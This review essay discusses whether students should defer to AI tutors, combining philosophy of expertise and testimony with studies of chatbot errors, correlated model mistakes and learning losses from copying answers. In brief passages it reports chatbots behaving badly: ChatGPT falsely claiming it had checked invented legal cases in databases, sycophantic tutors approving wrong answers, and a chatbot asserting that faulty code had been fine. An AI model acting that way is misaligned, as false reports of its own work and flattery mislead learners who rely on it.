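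Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, agrees that teachers can transmit understanding, even by lecturing. He defines understanding as systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another, and he thinks schools and universities exist partly to pass it on. But he argues that the best teaching also trains students to produce knowledge themselves. His example is the laboratory part of a chemistry course, where students are there to learn how to run experiments. If the purpose were to let them find out results at first hand, more experiments would always be better, and nobody designs a course that way. Students likewise work through a worksheet of thirty quadratics to practise solving them, since nobody needs the thirty pairs of solutions.

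### An authority that serves a novice

Jäger objects to preemption because he sees the role of authorities differently. In his handbook chapter, he points out that teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasons are sound and where they go wrong, not to abandon them all and adopt the teacher's view. Suppose a student thinks that 91 is prime because it is odd and doesn't end in 5. A tutor that replies "No, it is 7 × 13" has corrected her answer but not her reasoning, and she may go on to call 119 (7 × 17) prime for the same reason. Her reason does show that neither 2 nor 5 divides 91, but not that 91 is prime. Jäger calls a source that can help her see this a Socratic authority.

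Jäger and Malfatti's *The social fabric of understanding* (2020) develops the idea using Elgin's theory that people understand a subject when their beliefs, methods and standards about it support one another. People whose beliefs don't fit together may not have noticed, or may be convinced that they do fit. This is a problem for any tutor that waits for questions, because a student who is sure that odd numbers not ending in 5 are prime has no reason to ask about it. Jäger and Malfatti include what they call "epistemic empathy" among the virtues an authority needs to help such people.

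Croce agrees that helping novices takes special abilities, and he uses them to distinguish authorities from experts. His example of an expert, Professor Ivory Tower, knows a great deal of quantum mechanics but has no students and shares nothing with colleagues, so she is not an authority for anyone. An authority has to be sensitive to what the novice needs and can already follow. The hardest ability on Croce's list is leading people to work things out by asking them questions, which Socrates was known for.

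However, Croce denies that an authority must be Socratic, and he gives two examples of a grandmother teaching a boy. In the first, the boy believes that fish come to the surface to breathe once a day, at night. She gives him a better explanation and he accepts it. In the second, he believes that fish hold up a yacht in the harbour. She asks why no fishermen are trying to catch them, and then whether fish hold him up when he lies in the water. He says the water does, and realises his theory was wrong. She never states the answer, so he has nothing to defer to, and he doesn't even need to think she knows more than he does. But he learns in both cases, and Croce sees no reason to deny her authority in the first.

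He also limits how much of her own understanding a student should let an authority replace. Suppose a student has studied one philosophical debate thoroughly, and her professor knows less about it but more about recent theories that try to go beyond it. If she swapped her understanding for the professor's, she would lose detail that could help her make sense of the new theories. She should instead add what the professor tells her to what she already understands.

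By these standards, accuracy alone doesn't make an AI tutor a good authority for a beginner. A system that can prove research-level theorems may still misjudge which step a fourteen-year-old will find hard. Croce thinks an authority must have an ongoing relationship with novices to know what they need. A chatbot that starts each conversation with no record of the student has to find out what the student needs each time, or guess.

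### True beliefs or reasons

How much explanation a tutor owes a student depends partly on what education is for. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Alvin Goldman argues that education's fundamental aim is to promote knowledge, by which he means true belief. On this view, critical thinking is valuable because it helps people reach the truth. The view also allows for a lot of trust in teachers, since a reliable teacher can give students true beliefs by telling them things. Some trust is unavoidable anyway, because a teacher who supports each claim with another must eventually make one that the student accepts without further support.

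Israel Scheffler had set a more demanding standard in *The Language of Education* (1960). He held that teaching differs from other ways of getting people to believe things in that the teacher submits to the student's independent judgment and her demand for reasons. Harvey Siegel made this the basis of an educational ideal in *Educating Reason* (1988). He argued that schools should teach critical thinking because they owe students respect as persons and must prepare them to run their own lives as adults. He added that subjects such as science and history are traditions of reasoning, and that a democracy needs citizens who can judge arguments.

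Suppose two tutors' students hold exactly the same true beliefs for the rest of their lives, but only one of the tutors ever gave reasons. If true belief is all that matters, the tutors did equally well. Siegel would say that the one that gave no reasons failed its students. The two views differ less in practice, because students who can judge reasons will probably find more truths after they leave school, which gives Goldman grounds to recommend teaching with reasons too. Siegel also allows teachers to instil beliefs in children who are too young to weigh reasons, provided that the teaching prepares them to do so later. Both views therefore permit a good deal of deference early on. They disagree about a tutor that is always right but won't explain itself to a student who asks and could follow the explanation. Siegel has to object on principle, while Goldman has to object only if the refusal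 leads to fewer true beliefs.

In *Against Autonomy as an Educational Aim* (2006), Michael Hand questions whether schools should aim at autonomy. He separates two ordinary meanings of the word. One is the freedom to determine one's own actions, which depends on a person's circumstances and can't be taught. The other is the inclination to determine them oneself. Teachers could encourage this inclination, but Hand thinks they shouldn't, because it is often better to follow someone who knows more. A student with a strong inclination to decide for themselves would keep overruling a tutor that is right 95% of the time.

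This is a good objection to telling students always to think for themselves. It is weaker against epistemic autonomy understood as governing one's beliefs by reasons, since these include reasons to trust someone. Hand could reply that this kind of autonomy is only good judgment under a grander name. Even if that is right, good judgment about sources is still worth teaching.

Other philosophers have argued that trusting the right people is part of thinking well. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, who had to rely on each other because none of them could have done the work alone. He concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Elizabeth Fricker's *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006) argues that a person can defer without giving up her autonomy if she recognises that the speaker is well placed to know and better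 placed than she is.

These replies fit an adult choosing a doctor better than a pupil using whatever tutor her school has bought. Greco observes that small children can be gullible on their own, and that they learn well from what people tell them because adults keep insincere and incompetent speakers away from them. Parents and teachers therefore exercise most of the judgment that makes a seven-year-old's deference reasonable. The child must eventually make those judgments herself, and she will have had little practice if every tutor she used presented its answers as final.

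### Does skill with a tutor count as the student's own?

The comparison of 60 with 95 right answers depended on the assumption that a student's ability is what she can do alone. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to question this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind. If an AI tutor can play the same role for a student, perhaps her real score is 95, and testing her without the tutor is as unfair as testing Otto without his notebook.

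Duncan Pritchard has applied this idea to education, arguing that a student who uses a tool can be exercising her own intellectual abilities if she has properly integrated the tool into the way she thinks. In *Autonomy, Cognitive Offloading, and Education* (2018), J. Adam Carter argues that students can hand mental tasks to tools without losing their intellectual autonomy.

An AI tutor differs considerably from Otto's notebook, though. Otto wrote the entries himself, and Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind partly because he accepts those entries automatically. A tutor composes a new answer each time, so the student hasn't already endorsed it. If she stops to check the answer, she isn't accepting it automatically either. The case for calling the tutor's knowledge hers therefore weakens as she questions the tutor more.

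Even if a tool extends someone's abilities, it may replace the one she is trying to acquire. Chen (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, uses weather forecasting as an example of sensible delegation. People rely on a network of meteorologists, instruments and computer models instead of watching the sky, and they are better informed for it. But a meteorology student who only read the forecast wouldn't learn meteorology. Likewise, an economics student can leave long division to a machine, but a ten-year-old who is learning it needs to work through the problems herself.

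Careful checking doesn't solve this problem. In *Tools or crutches?*, Balzan, Angeli and colleagues describe a student in a basic programming course who asks a chatbot for the solution to an exercise. She can easily verify it by running the code. She could do that with every exercise, never accept a wrong answer, and finish the course unable to write a program. Balzan and colleagues call someone in this position "hardly a student anymore". Similarly, putting 2 and 3 back into the equation protects the student from a false belief but doesn't teach her to factor.

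### Can an AI have a teacher's authority?

Flenady and Sparrow argue in *Cut the bullshit* (2025) that an AI system can't be a tutor, however accurate it becomes. Telling someone that something is true commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons if challenged. Only an agent that others can hold responsible can make that commitment. Like many philosophers, they think machines are not such agents, which is why it would make no sense to jail a military drone for killing civilians. They conclude that AI systems can't give testimony. When people nevertheless treat an output as a report about the world, there is a "testimony gap", because it is unclear which person should answer for it.

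The "bullshit" of the title is Harry Frankfurt's term for speech, true or false, by someone who doesn't care which it is. Flenady and Sparrow accept that AI outputs may be right most of the time and may help to justify a belief, so their argument doesn't rule out that an AI could be an authority in the way a satellite navigation system is. They are concerned with the accountability that teachers also have. Students can question a teacher's claims and expect her to defend them, and she holds them to the same standard. Advice that students should take responsibility for their AI tutor's mistakes reverses this relationship, since novices must then vouch for claims they can't yet assess.

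Some educators propose instead that teachers train students to judge AI outputs by the standards of their subject. Flenady and Sparrow reply that students come to care about those standards through people who hold them to them, and that students will have less contact with such people if AI tutors replace teachers. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* adds that teachers show students what it is like to be committed to a standard, and that students work partly because someone will be proud of their effort or disappointed by the lack of it. An AI tool can demonstrate how to construct an argument, but students know that it has no such feelings. The post says this can also be an advantage, since a student who is embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a judgmental teacher is better off asking an AI tutor than going to the internet forum where people usually discuss it.

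The argument from responsibility is most convincing when a student has to take something on trust. It matters little when she can follow every line of a factoring problem. But when a tutor tells her that most historians have abandoned some theory of the war's origins, she is relying on someone to be accountable for the claim, and there may be no such person. An AI tutor can at least respond to a challenge with further reasons, but it has no reputation or job to lose if they turn out to be bad.

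Even so, institutions can make a source dependable when the speaker has little concern for truth. In Greco's example, clients can rely on a lawyer who doesn't care about truth as such, because contracts, regulations and professional standards give her reason to be honest and competent. Accreditation, licensing and peer review do something similar for schools and universities. A school or company could in principle take responsibility for an AI tutor in the same way, by testing it, correcting its errors and accepting liability for them. This would close much of the testimony gap, but the student would still lack a relationship with someone who knows her work and expects something of her.

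Tanchuk and Taylor (2025), in *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors*, also treat trust as a shared responsibility, which includes a duty to work together to improve the environment people learn in. They propose five criteria for judging how far to trust a person, a tool or an institution: epistemic motivation, inclusivity, accountability, accuracy and reciprocal transparency. Flenady and Sparrow find no accountability in the tutor itself, but because Tanchuk and Taylor also apply their criteria to institutions, a school might supply the accountability its software lacks. A student can't easily judge a company's motives or a system's accuracy from a chat window, however, so other people will have to do much of the judging.

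Balzan and colleagues offer schools a procedure for deciding how to use such tools. They call it "autonomy budgeting" because it treats autonomy as a resource divided among people and machines. A school lists everyone and everything involved in a course, including the AI, and describes what autonomy each has now. Before settling on a policy, it discusses how the new tool would change this, what might follow, and who would gain or lose. The proposal distinguishes three kinds of autonomy: control over one's own thinking, the ability to evaluate knowledge critically, and the capacity to question those in power. A gain in one can hide a loss in another. For instance, a student who asks for a summary of a long text saves effort but gives up control over what the summary omits.

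The procedure makes a school ask what students will stop doing, which is easy to forget when a tool saves everyone time. But Balzan and colleagues prefer to keep the discussion qualitative, so the budget has no unit, and two schools could reach opposite verdicts on the same tutor with no way to tell which was right. They suggest testing such judgments with surveys of how autonomous students feel, records of how they use the tool, and tests before and after its introduction. They also warn that students may feel more autonomous at first while losing the capacity for critical dissent in the long term, so surveys alone could mislead.

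## Can a novice tell when an AI tutor is wrong?

The arguments for deferring to a tutor assume that the student has some idea of how reliable it is, and a beginner is badly placed to find out. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice-expert problem. How can someone who lacks expertise, and so can't rely on her own opinions about a subject, have good reason to trust one expert over another? John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thinks it needn't be, and he lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

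- the arguments that the experts offer
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by other experts, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

Goldman considered two experts who disagree, such as opposing witnesses in a trial. A student usually has one tutor and must decide whether to believe its answer, but she can look for the same evidence.

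### What a fluent answer proves

If a novice can follow an expert's argument, she can judge the conclusion for herself, as with a factored quadratic. This often fails in other cases because arguments contain what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only an expert can judge. Exoteric statements are those a novice can judge too. If a tutor argues that German war plans caused the First World War, a student can look up whether the plans involved invading Belgium, but she can't judge whether they left the government as little choice as the tutor claims.

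She might instead judge the tutor by how well it argues. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and her rival answers none, a listener has some reason to believe the first knows more, even if the listener can't assess the answers. He trusts speed and smoothness less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

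A chatbot can answer any objection in seconds and in good prose, whichever side it is defending. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) explains why this is misleading. People tend to learn something about a subject while they pick up its vocabulary, so sounding like a physicist is some evidence of knowing physics. This doesn't hold for chatbots, because their training lets them imitate expert prose whether or not the content is true. Magnus also claims that chatbots have no model of anything except language. AI systems that prove new theorems are evidence against that claim, but his point about style doesn't depend on it. A tutor that is right 98% of the time writes its wrong answers just as well as its right ones, so a student can't tell them apart by the quality of the writing.

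Human experts sometimes show hesitation or self-doubt when they reach the limits of their knowledge. Lange argues that AI systems lack these signs of failure. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure may not help either. In 2023, a court fined two lawyers for citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Magnus recounts that when one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

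*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes slips that students can spot, such as a single wrong word, from wrong explanations that are worded convincingly. The slips mostly distract students or waste their time, while the wrong explanations can leave them misunderstanding the concept. A student who has caught several slips may therefore overestimate her chance of catching an error that matters.

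### Asking another chatbot

A student who doubts an answer can put the same question to a second chatbot. Goldman warns against simply counting the experts on each side. A guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so hearing a claim from a hundred of them is no better than hearing it from him. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Once a source X has asserted a claim, agreement from another source Y multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

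P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

A devoted follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true if Y agrees 80% of the time in both cases. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong.

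If two tutors each get 95% of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, the odds that a shared answer is right are 361 to 1. If the second tutor still gets 95% right but repeats half of the first one's errors, then in 1,000 questions they agree on the right answer 925 times and on the wrong one 25 times, and the odds are only 37 to 1. This is still better than the 19 to 1 for one tutor alone. But a student who thinks the tutors are independent will expect one error in about 360 shared answers, when the true figure is one in 38.

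Real chatbots do share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 AI models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this, since two good models that both answer a wrongly marked question correctly would count as sharing an error.

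Asking several models and taking the majority answer isn't a reliable way for a novice to catch an AI tutor's errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors probably explain only part of this gap, because the vote also counted weak and strong models equally. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a student who asked all 15 would almost always see the correct answer, but she couldn't rely on the vote to identify it.

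Getting the same answer from a chatbot twice is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to hard science and mathematics questions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are now outdated. Each model was right more often on questions it answered more consistently, but the relationship was weak. On the science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Current models get far more of these questions right, but they can still repeat a mistake.

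Disagreement between chatbots is more useful to a student than agreement. If two chatbots give different answers to a question that has only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so she knows to look into that question further.

### Credentials and motives

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) likewise describes expertise as requiring outside recognition as well as accomplishment, and notes that generative AI has not gone through the usual process of earning it.

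People trust some machines that have no credentials. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, and argues that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it can and can't do. Students know that a calculator can do arithmetic but can't write history essays. A chatbot will answer questions on almost any subject, so it is much harder to tell where its competence ends.

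The closest thing many chatbots have to a credential is a benchmark score, which is an average over a fixed set of questions for one version of the model. Magnus points out that developers may adjust a chatbot between one conversation and the next, so its reliability can change. A high score on a test of knowledge also doesn't show that a chatbot can teach. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had configured, lists approving a student's wrong answer and marking a right answer wrong among its types of failure. In its example, a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot replies, "Exactly right, well done." A model can be excellent at multiplication and still miss a student's mistake. Most students can't test for this, but a school can before it buys a tutor.

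Novices can often find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company has a similar interest in the results of studies of its own tutor. It also gains when a student enjoys using the tutor and comes back, although it gains nothing from convincing her that 91 is prime. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (2025), on Punya Mishra's blog, argues that companies design chatbots to agree with users and keep them engaged. It adds that the problem grows over a conversation, as the chatbot confirms an error, the student builds on it, and the chatbot then elaborates on what she has added.

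A tutor that would agree with a student whether or not she was right is, in Goldman's terms, a non-discriminating reflector of her. If she writes "91 is prime, isn't it?" and the tutor agrees, its agreement is no evidence that she is right. She can reduce the problem by asking "Is 91 prime?" without revealing what she thinks. Comparing several chatbots won't expose the bias toward agreement if they all share it. Goldman makes a similar point about biases that run through a whole academic field.

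### Building up a track record

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but to know how often an expert has been right, she has to know the right answers, which she lacks. His solution is that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) later. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. People who can't repair an air conditioner can also tell whether it works after a repair. Since there are so many ways to get a repair wrong, a repairer who keeps succeeding is unlikely to be guessing.

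A student can check an AI tutor's solution to an equation by substituting it back, and she can check its answer to an exercise once her teacher has marked it. She can never check its account of the causes of the First World War in these ways. She can therefore build up a track record for the tutor on quadratics, but she would most like to have one for history. Magnus warns that a chatbot's reliability varies with the topic and even with the wording of the question, so she can't safely apply the record on quadratics to history.

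A novice also needs a long record of a tutor's answers to learn much about how often it is wrong. A tutor that gets 10% of its answers wrong has only a 0.5% chance of answering fifty questions in a row correctly, so fifty right answers are good evidence that a tutor is wrong less often than that. But they don't rule out an error rate of 2% or 5%, because a tutor would still have a 36% chance of getting all fifty right at the first rate and an 8% chance at the second.

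Even a simple check can take some skill to interpret. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), one student got an error message they couldn't understand, while the chatbot claimed to have resolved the error. Another was working on an exercise with a deliberate mistake in its code. After failing several times to correct it, the chatbot claimed the code had been fine all along.

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are good but argues that people need expertise to apply them well. For example, someone who wants to know whether scientists agree independently or just follow each other has to know when specialists in that field are right to rely on one another. He concludes that people can use the criteria only to extend their existing trust to new sources. A student who trusts her textbook can compare the tutor's answers with it, but the criteria won't help much if she has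 nothing reliable to start from. Most students do have a textbook or a teacher they can trust, but it is less clear that they use them to check the tutor's answers.

### Planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied this with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics it taught and placed it in an environment similar to an online course. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and web search as they wished. Each chatbot response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

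On average, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an account from Li's university. Participants who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none. These scores measure performance rather than learning, but Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and lowered participants' belief in their own abilities.

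Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, so they may have caught more than 15%. The study was also a quasi-experiment without full random assignment. Differences between the groups could therefore explain part of the gap in practice scores, but probably not all of it, since the gap was at least thirty points.

Some participants felt the need to check an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a sensible way for a statistician to save time, but it fails novices. Suppose the chatbot explains that the median is the sum of the values divided by how many there are, which is actually the mean. A student who has never heard of the median knows nothing that conflicts with this. A student who already confuses the two is worse off, because the error seems to confirm what she believes.

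Other participants accepted answers because they thought the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and among participants who knew less about the subject beforehand.

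Li suggests that teachers might keep such chatbots away from students who are new to a concept, and introduce them once students know the basics and are preparing for a test. This would protect the most vulnerable students but deny explanations to those who need them most. Changing how the chatbot answers may help a little. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that people detected logical errors better when the chatbot wrote less, while constant expressions of uncertainty had mixed effects on learning.

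A randomised trial, *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. Its 252 learners received twelve mathematics problems. AI-generated feedback was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for a third, while a control group got no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson. Those with accurate feedback improved more than the control group, but so did those whose feedback was always wrong. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not.

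Steinbach and colleagues think that learners whose feedback was always wrong noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. These learners did spend more time on the problems than the control group, and were more confused. But a good tutor that is wrong once in fifty answers gives a student no such pattern of errors to notice. The trial does suggest that a student can learn from an error if she catches it. Learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback, which fits Li's advice to teach the basics first.

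### Ignoring good answers

Students can also fail by rejecting correct help. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 university students used GPT-4 to work on quiz problems in late 2023. GPT-4 gave a wrong answer in 17.8% of the conversations. Students ignored correct, relevant help and then got the problem wrong in 46 of the 315 conversations (14.6%). They followed wrong advice and got the problem wrong in only 13.

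The students seem to have been bad at telling good help from bad. They followed 131 of the 212 correct and relevant answers, or 62%, and 30 of the 56 wrong ones, or 54%. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. Even when they followed correct help, they got the problem wrong about half the time. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy and was correctly told to divide heat by temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula requires kelvins.

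These counts are approximate. Another AI model judged whether each answer was correct and whether the student followed it, and its judgments matched those of human experts in just over 85% of test cases. Students who followed answers the model marked wrong solved the problem 17 times out of 30, slightly more often than students who followed answers it marked correct. Some of the answers marked wrong were therefore probably right.

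Students also show signs of independence in more recent data. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues examined 9,490 chats from benchmarks and real use, and found that real students often bypass a tutor's guidance to pursue their own goals. They add that this isn't necessarily bad for learning. However, a student who readily skips a tutor's hints may still not doubt its facts.

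### When errors are rare

Suppose a student gets 1,000 answers from a tutor, 2% of which are wrong. She flags 15% of the wrong answers, which is about the rate at which Li's participants reported errors. Assume that she also flags 5% of the right ones. On average, the results are as follows:

| | Tutor wrong | Tutor right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 931 | 948 |
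| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only three of her 52 flags, or about 6%, are correct. If she rejected every answer she flagged, she would lose 49 right answers to avoid three wrong ones. She learns even less from not flagging an answer, because 1.8% of the answers she doesn't flag are wrong, compared with 2% of all answers.

The novice is three times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, so a flag triples the odds that an answer is wrong. But odds that start very low are still low after tripling. With a tutor that got 10% of its answers wrong, 25% of her flags would be correct, compared with only 0.6% for a tutor that got 0.2% wrong. A school trial of Google's tutoring model LearnLM found very low error rates, so they are realistic in at least some settings.

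More accurate tutors are better for the student overall. The number of errors she fails to flag falls from 85 in 1,000 with the worst of these tutors to fewer than two with the best. But checking also turns up fewer errors for the time it takes. With the tutor that gets 2% wrong, she would spend more than four hours checking her 52 flags at five minutes each, and would find three errors at most. With the best tutor, she would usually find none. She could reasonably decide to stop checking, except where a mistake would matter a lot, such as in a concept that the rest of the course depends on. A better tutor's remaining errors may also be harder to notice, in which case she would catch fewer than 15% of them.

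Becoming more suspicious doesn't make a student's flags more accurate. If she flagged 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, she would catch twice as many errors, but still only 6% of her flags would be correct. She needs a check that raises fewer false alarms, such as substituting a solution back into the equation. Such a check stays useful no matter how rare the tutor's errors are.

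When students have no such check, they can pool their doubts. Suppose 100 students all see the same 1,000 answers, and each flags wrong and right answers at the original rates of 15% and 5%. A wrong answer will get 15 flags on average, and a right one will get five. If their teacher checks only the answers with at least 12 flags, about four in five of those will be wrong, and the teacher will catch more than 80% of the tutor's errors. But this works only if the students' doubts are independent, which is the same reason Goldman gives for not simply counting experts. If a wrong explanation is so persuasive that almost nobody doubts it, asking more students won't expose it.

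## What happens to students when an AI supplies the answers?

A student who catches all of an AI tutor's errors can still learn very little if the tutor does all the work. Few studies can show how much learning students lose this way. *The 50 Percent Problem*, a post on the newsletter buildcognitiveresonance, cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which used methods that can establish cause and effect.

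### Copying in mathematics class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on their own, then took a closed-book exam without a laptop. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Practice and exam scores both counted toward grades, so students had a reason to do well on both.

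The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old. It was instructed to help students through the problem but also to follow their requests carefully, so students who asked for the answer usually got it. The remaining students had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

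On a scale of 0 to 100, students with only their books averaged 28 in practice and 32 in the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by 14 points and lowered exam scores by 5. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 36 points and left exam scores almost unchanged. Relative to the book group's averages, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, while GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%. These percentages look dramatic partly because the averages were low. The exam loss with GPT Base is about 0.2 SD, which is large by Kraft's benchmark, though a narrow test straight after a lesson tends to inflate effects.

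GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by letting them skip the practice. It made enough mistakes to mislead them. Bastani and colleagues asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. It used a faulty method in 42% of its answers and made arithmetic errors in 8%. But if the faulty methods had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems similar to those where GPT Base used such methods, and the researchers found no clear sign of that.

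They found better evidence of copying. GPT Base's arithmetic errors lowered students' practice scores about as much as its faulty methods did, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors much easier to spot. This suggests that many students weren't reading the working. The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?"

Most of the drop in exam scores might have occurred even if the chatbot had made no errors. Bastani and colleagues estimated how the drop varied with the chatbot's errors, and their figures imply that an error-free chatbot would have lowered scores by about 3.5 points instead of 5. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no drop at all.

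Students with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Each exam came minutes after the practice it tested, so the results don't show whether the loss would last until the end of term, or whether students would have made it up when they next revised the topic.

A newer trial reached a similar result with university students. In *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026), Li, Liu and Ye studied 583 students in 12 analytics courses in China. According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog post reviewing the paper, students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.1 points higher in practice than students with a search engine, but 4.2 points lower on a later pen-and-paper exam. On multiple-choice questions, they scored 7.7 points lower. This comparison is stricter than the Turkish trial's because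 both groups could look things up on a computer.

Other students in the trial used a version instructed to break the problem down, supply background and withhold the final answer. They scored 9.2 points higher in the exam than the search-engine group. That is a notably better result than the Turkish hint-giving tutor's, which only avoided a loss, and it took about 200 words of instructions. The post also reports that more practice time went with higher exam scores for students using the guided version, but not for those using the standard one. Students chose how long to practise, however, so the keener ones may account for some of that. The post gives two different sets of first names for the researchers, which is a reason to treat its figures with some caution.

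### Right answers, and giving up

The chatbot in Turkey was wrong about half the time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of an AI that gives correct answers. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults, recruited through an online research platform and paid a few dollars each.

In the first experiment, participants worked on 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and moving on to three-step problems. About half had an AI assistant, GPT-5, for the first 12. The researchers gave it each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The other participants did all 15 alone. Anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution, so both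 groups had some chance to learn from their mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also measured whether people kept trying, using the share of the final problems they skipped. Every problem had a "skip" button. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the results, so a participant who was unsure lost nothing by guessing. The researchers therefore treat a skip as a decision not to try.

The second experiment repeated the first with changes to its design, and the third used reading-comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, the American college entrance test. In the third, the researchers also counted any answer that came within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage by then. On the final three problems, which everyone did without AI, the averages were:

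| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, no-AI group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is almost certainly too large. Liu and colleagues tried to leave out people who couldn't do fractions by excluding anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but such people could still pass with GPT-5's help. Together with an attention check, this rule removed about a quarter of the no-AI group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members, as the researchers point out. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 SD.

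The evidence on giving up is weaker than the evidence on scores. In the second experiment, the largest, the difference in skipping was small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the reading experiment, but that had only 168 people. In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half the size of the gap in correct answers. So even if the AI group would have correctly answered every extra problem it skipped, roughly half of the gap came from people who tried a problem and got it wrong.

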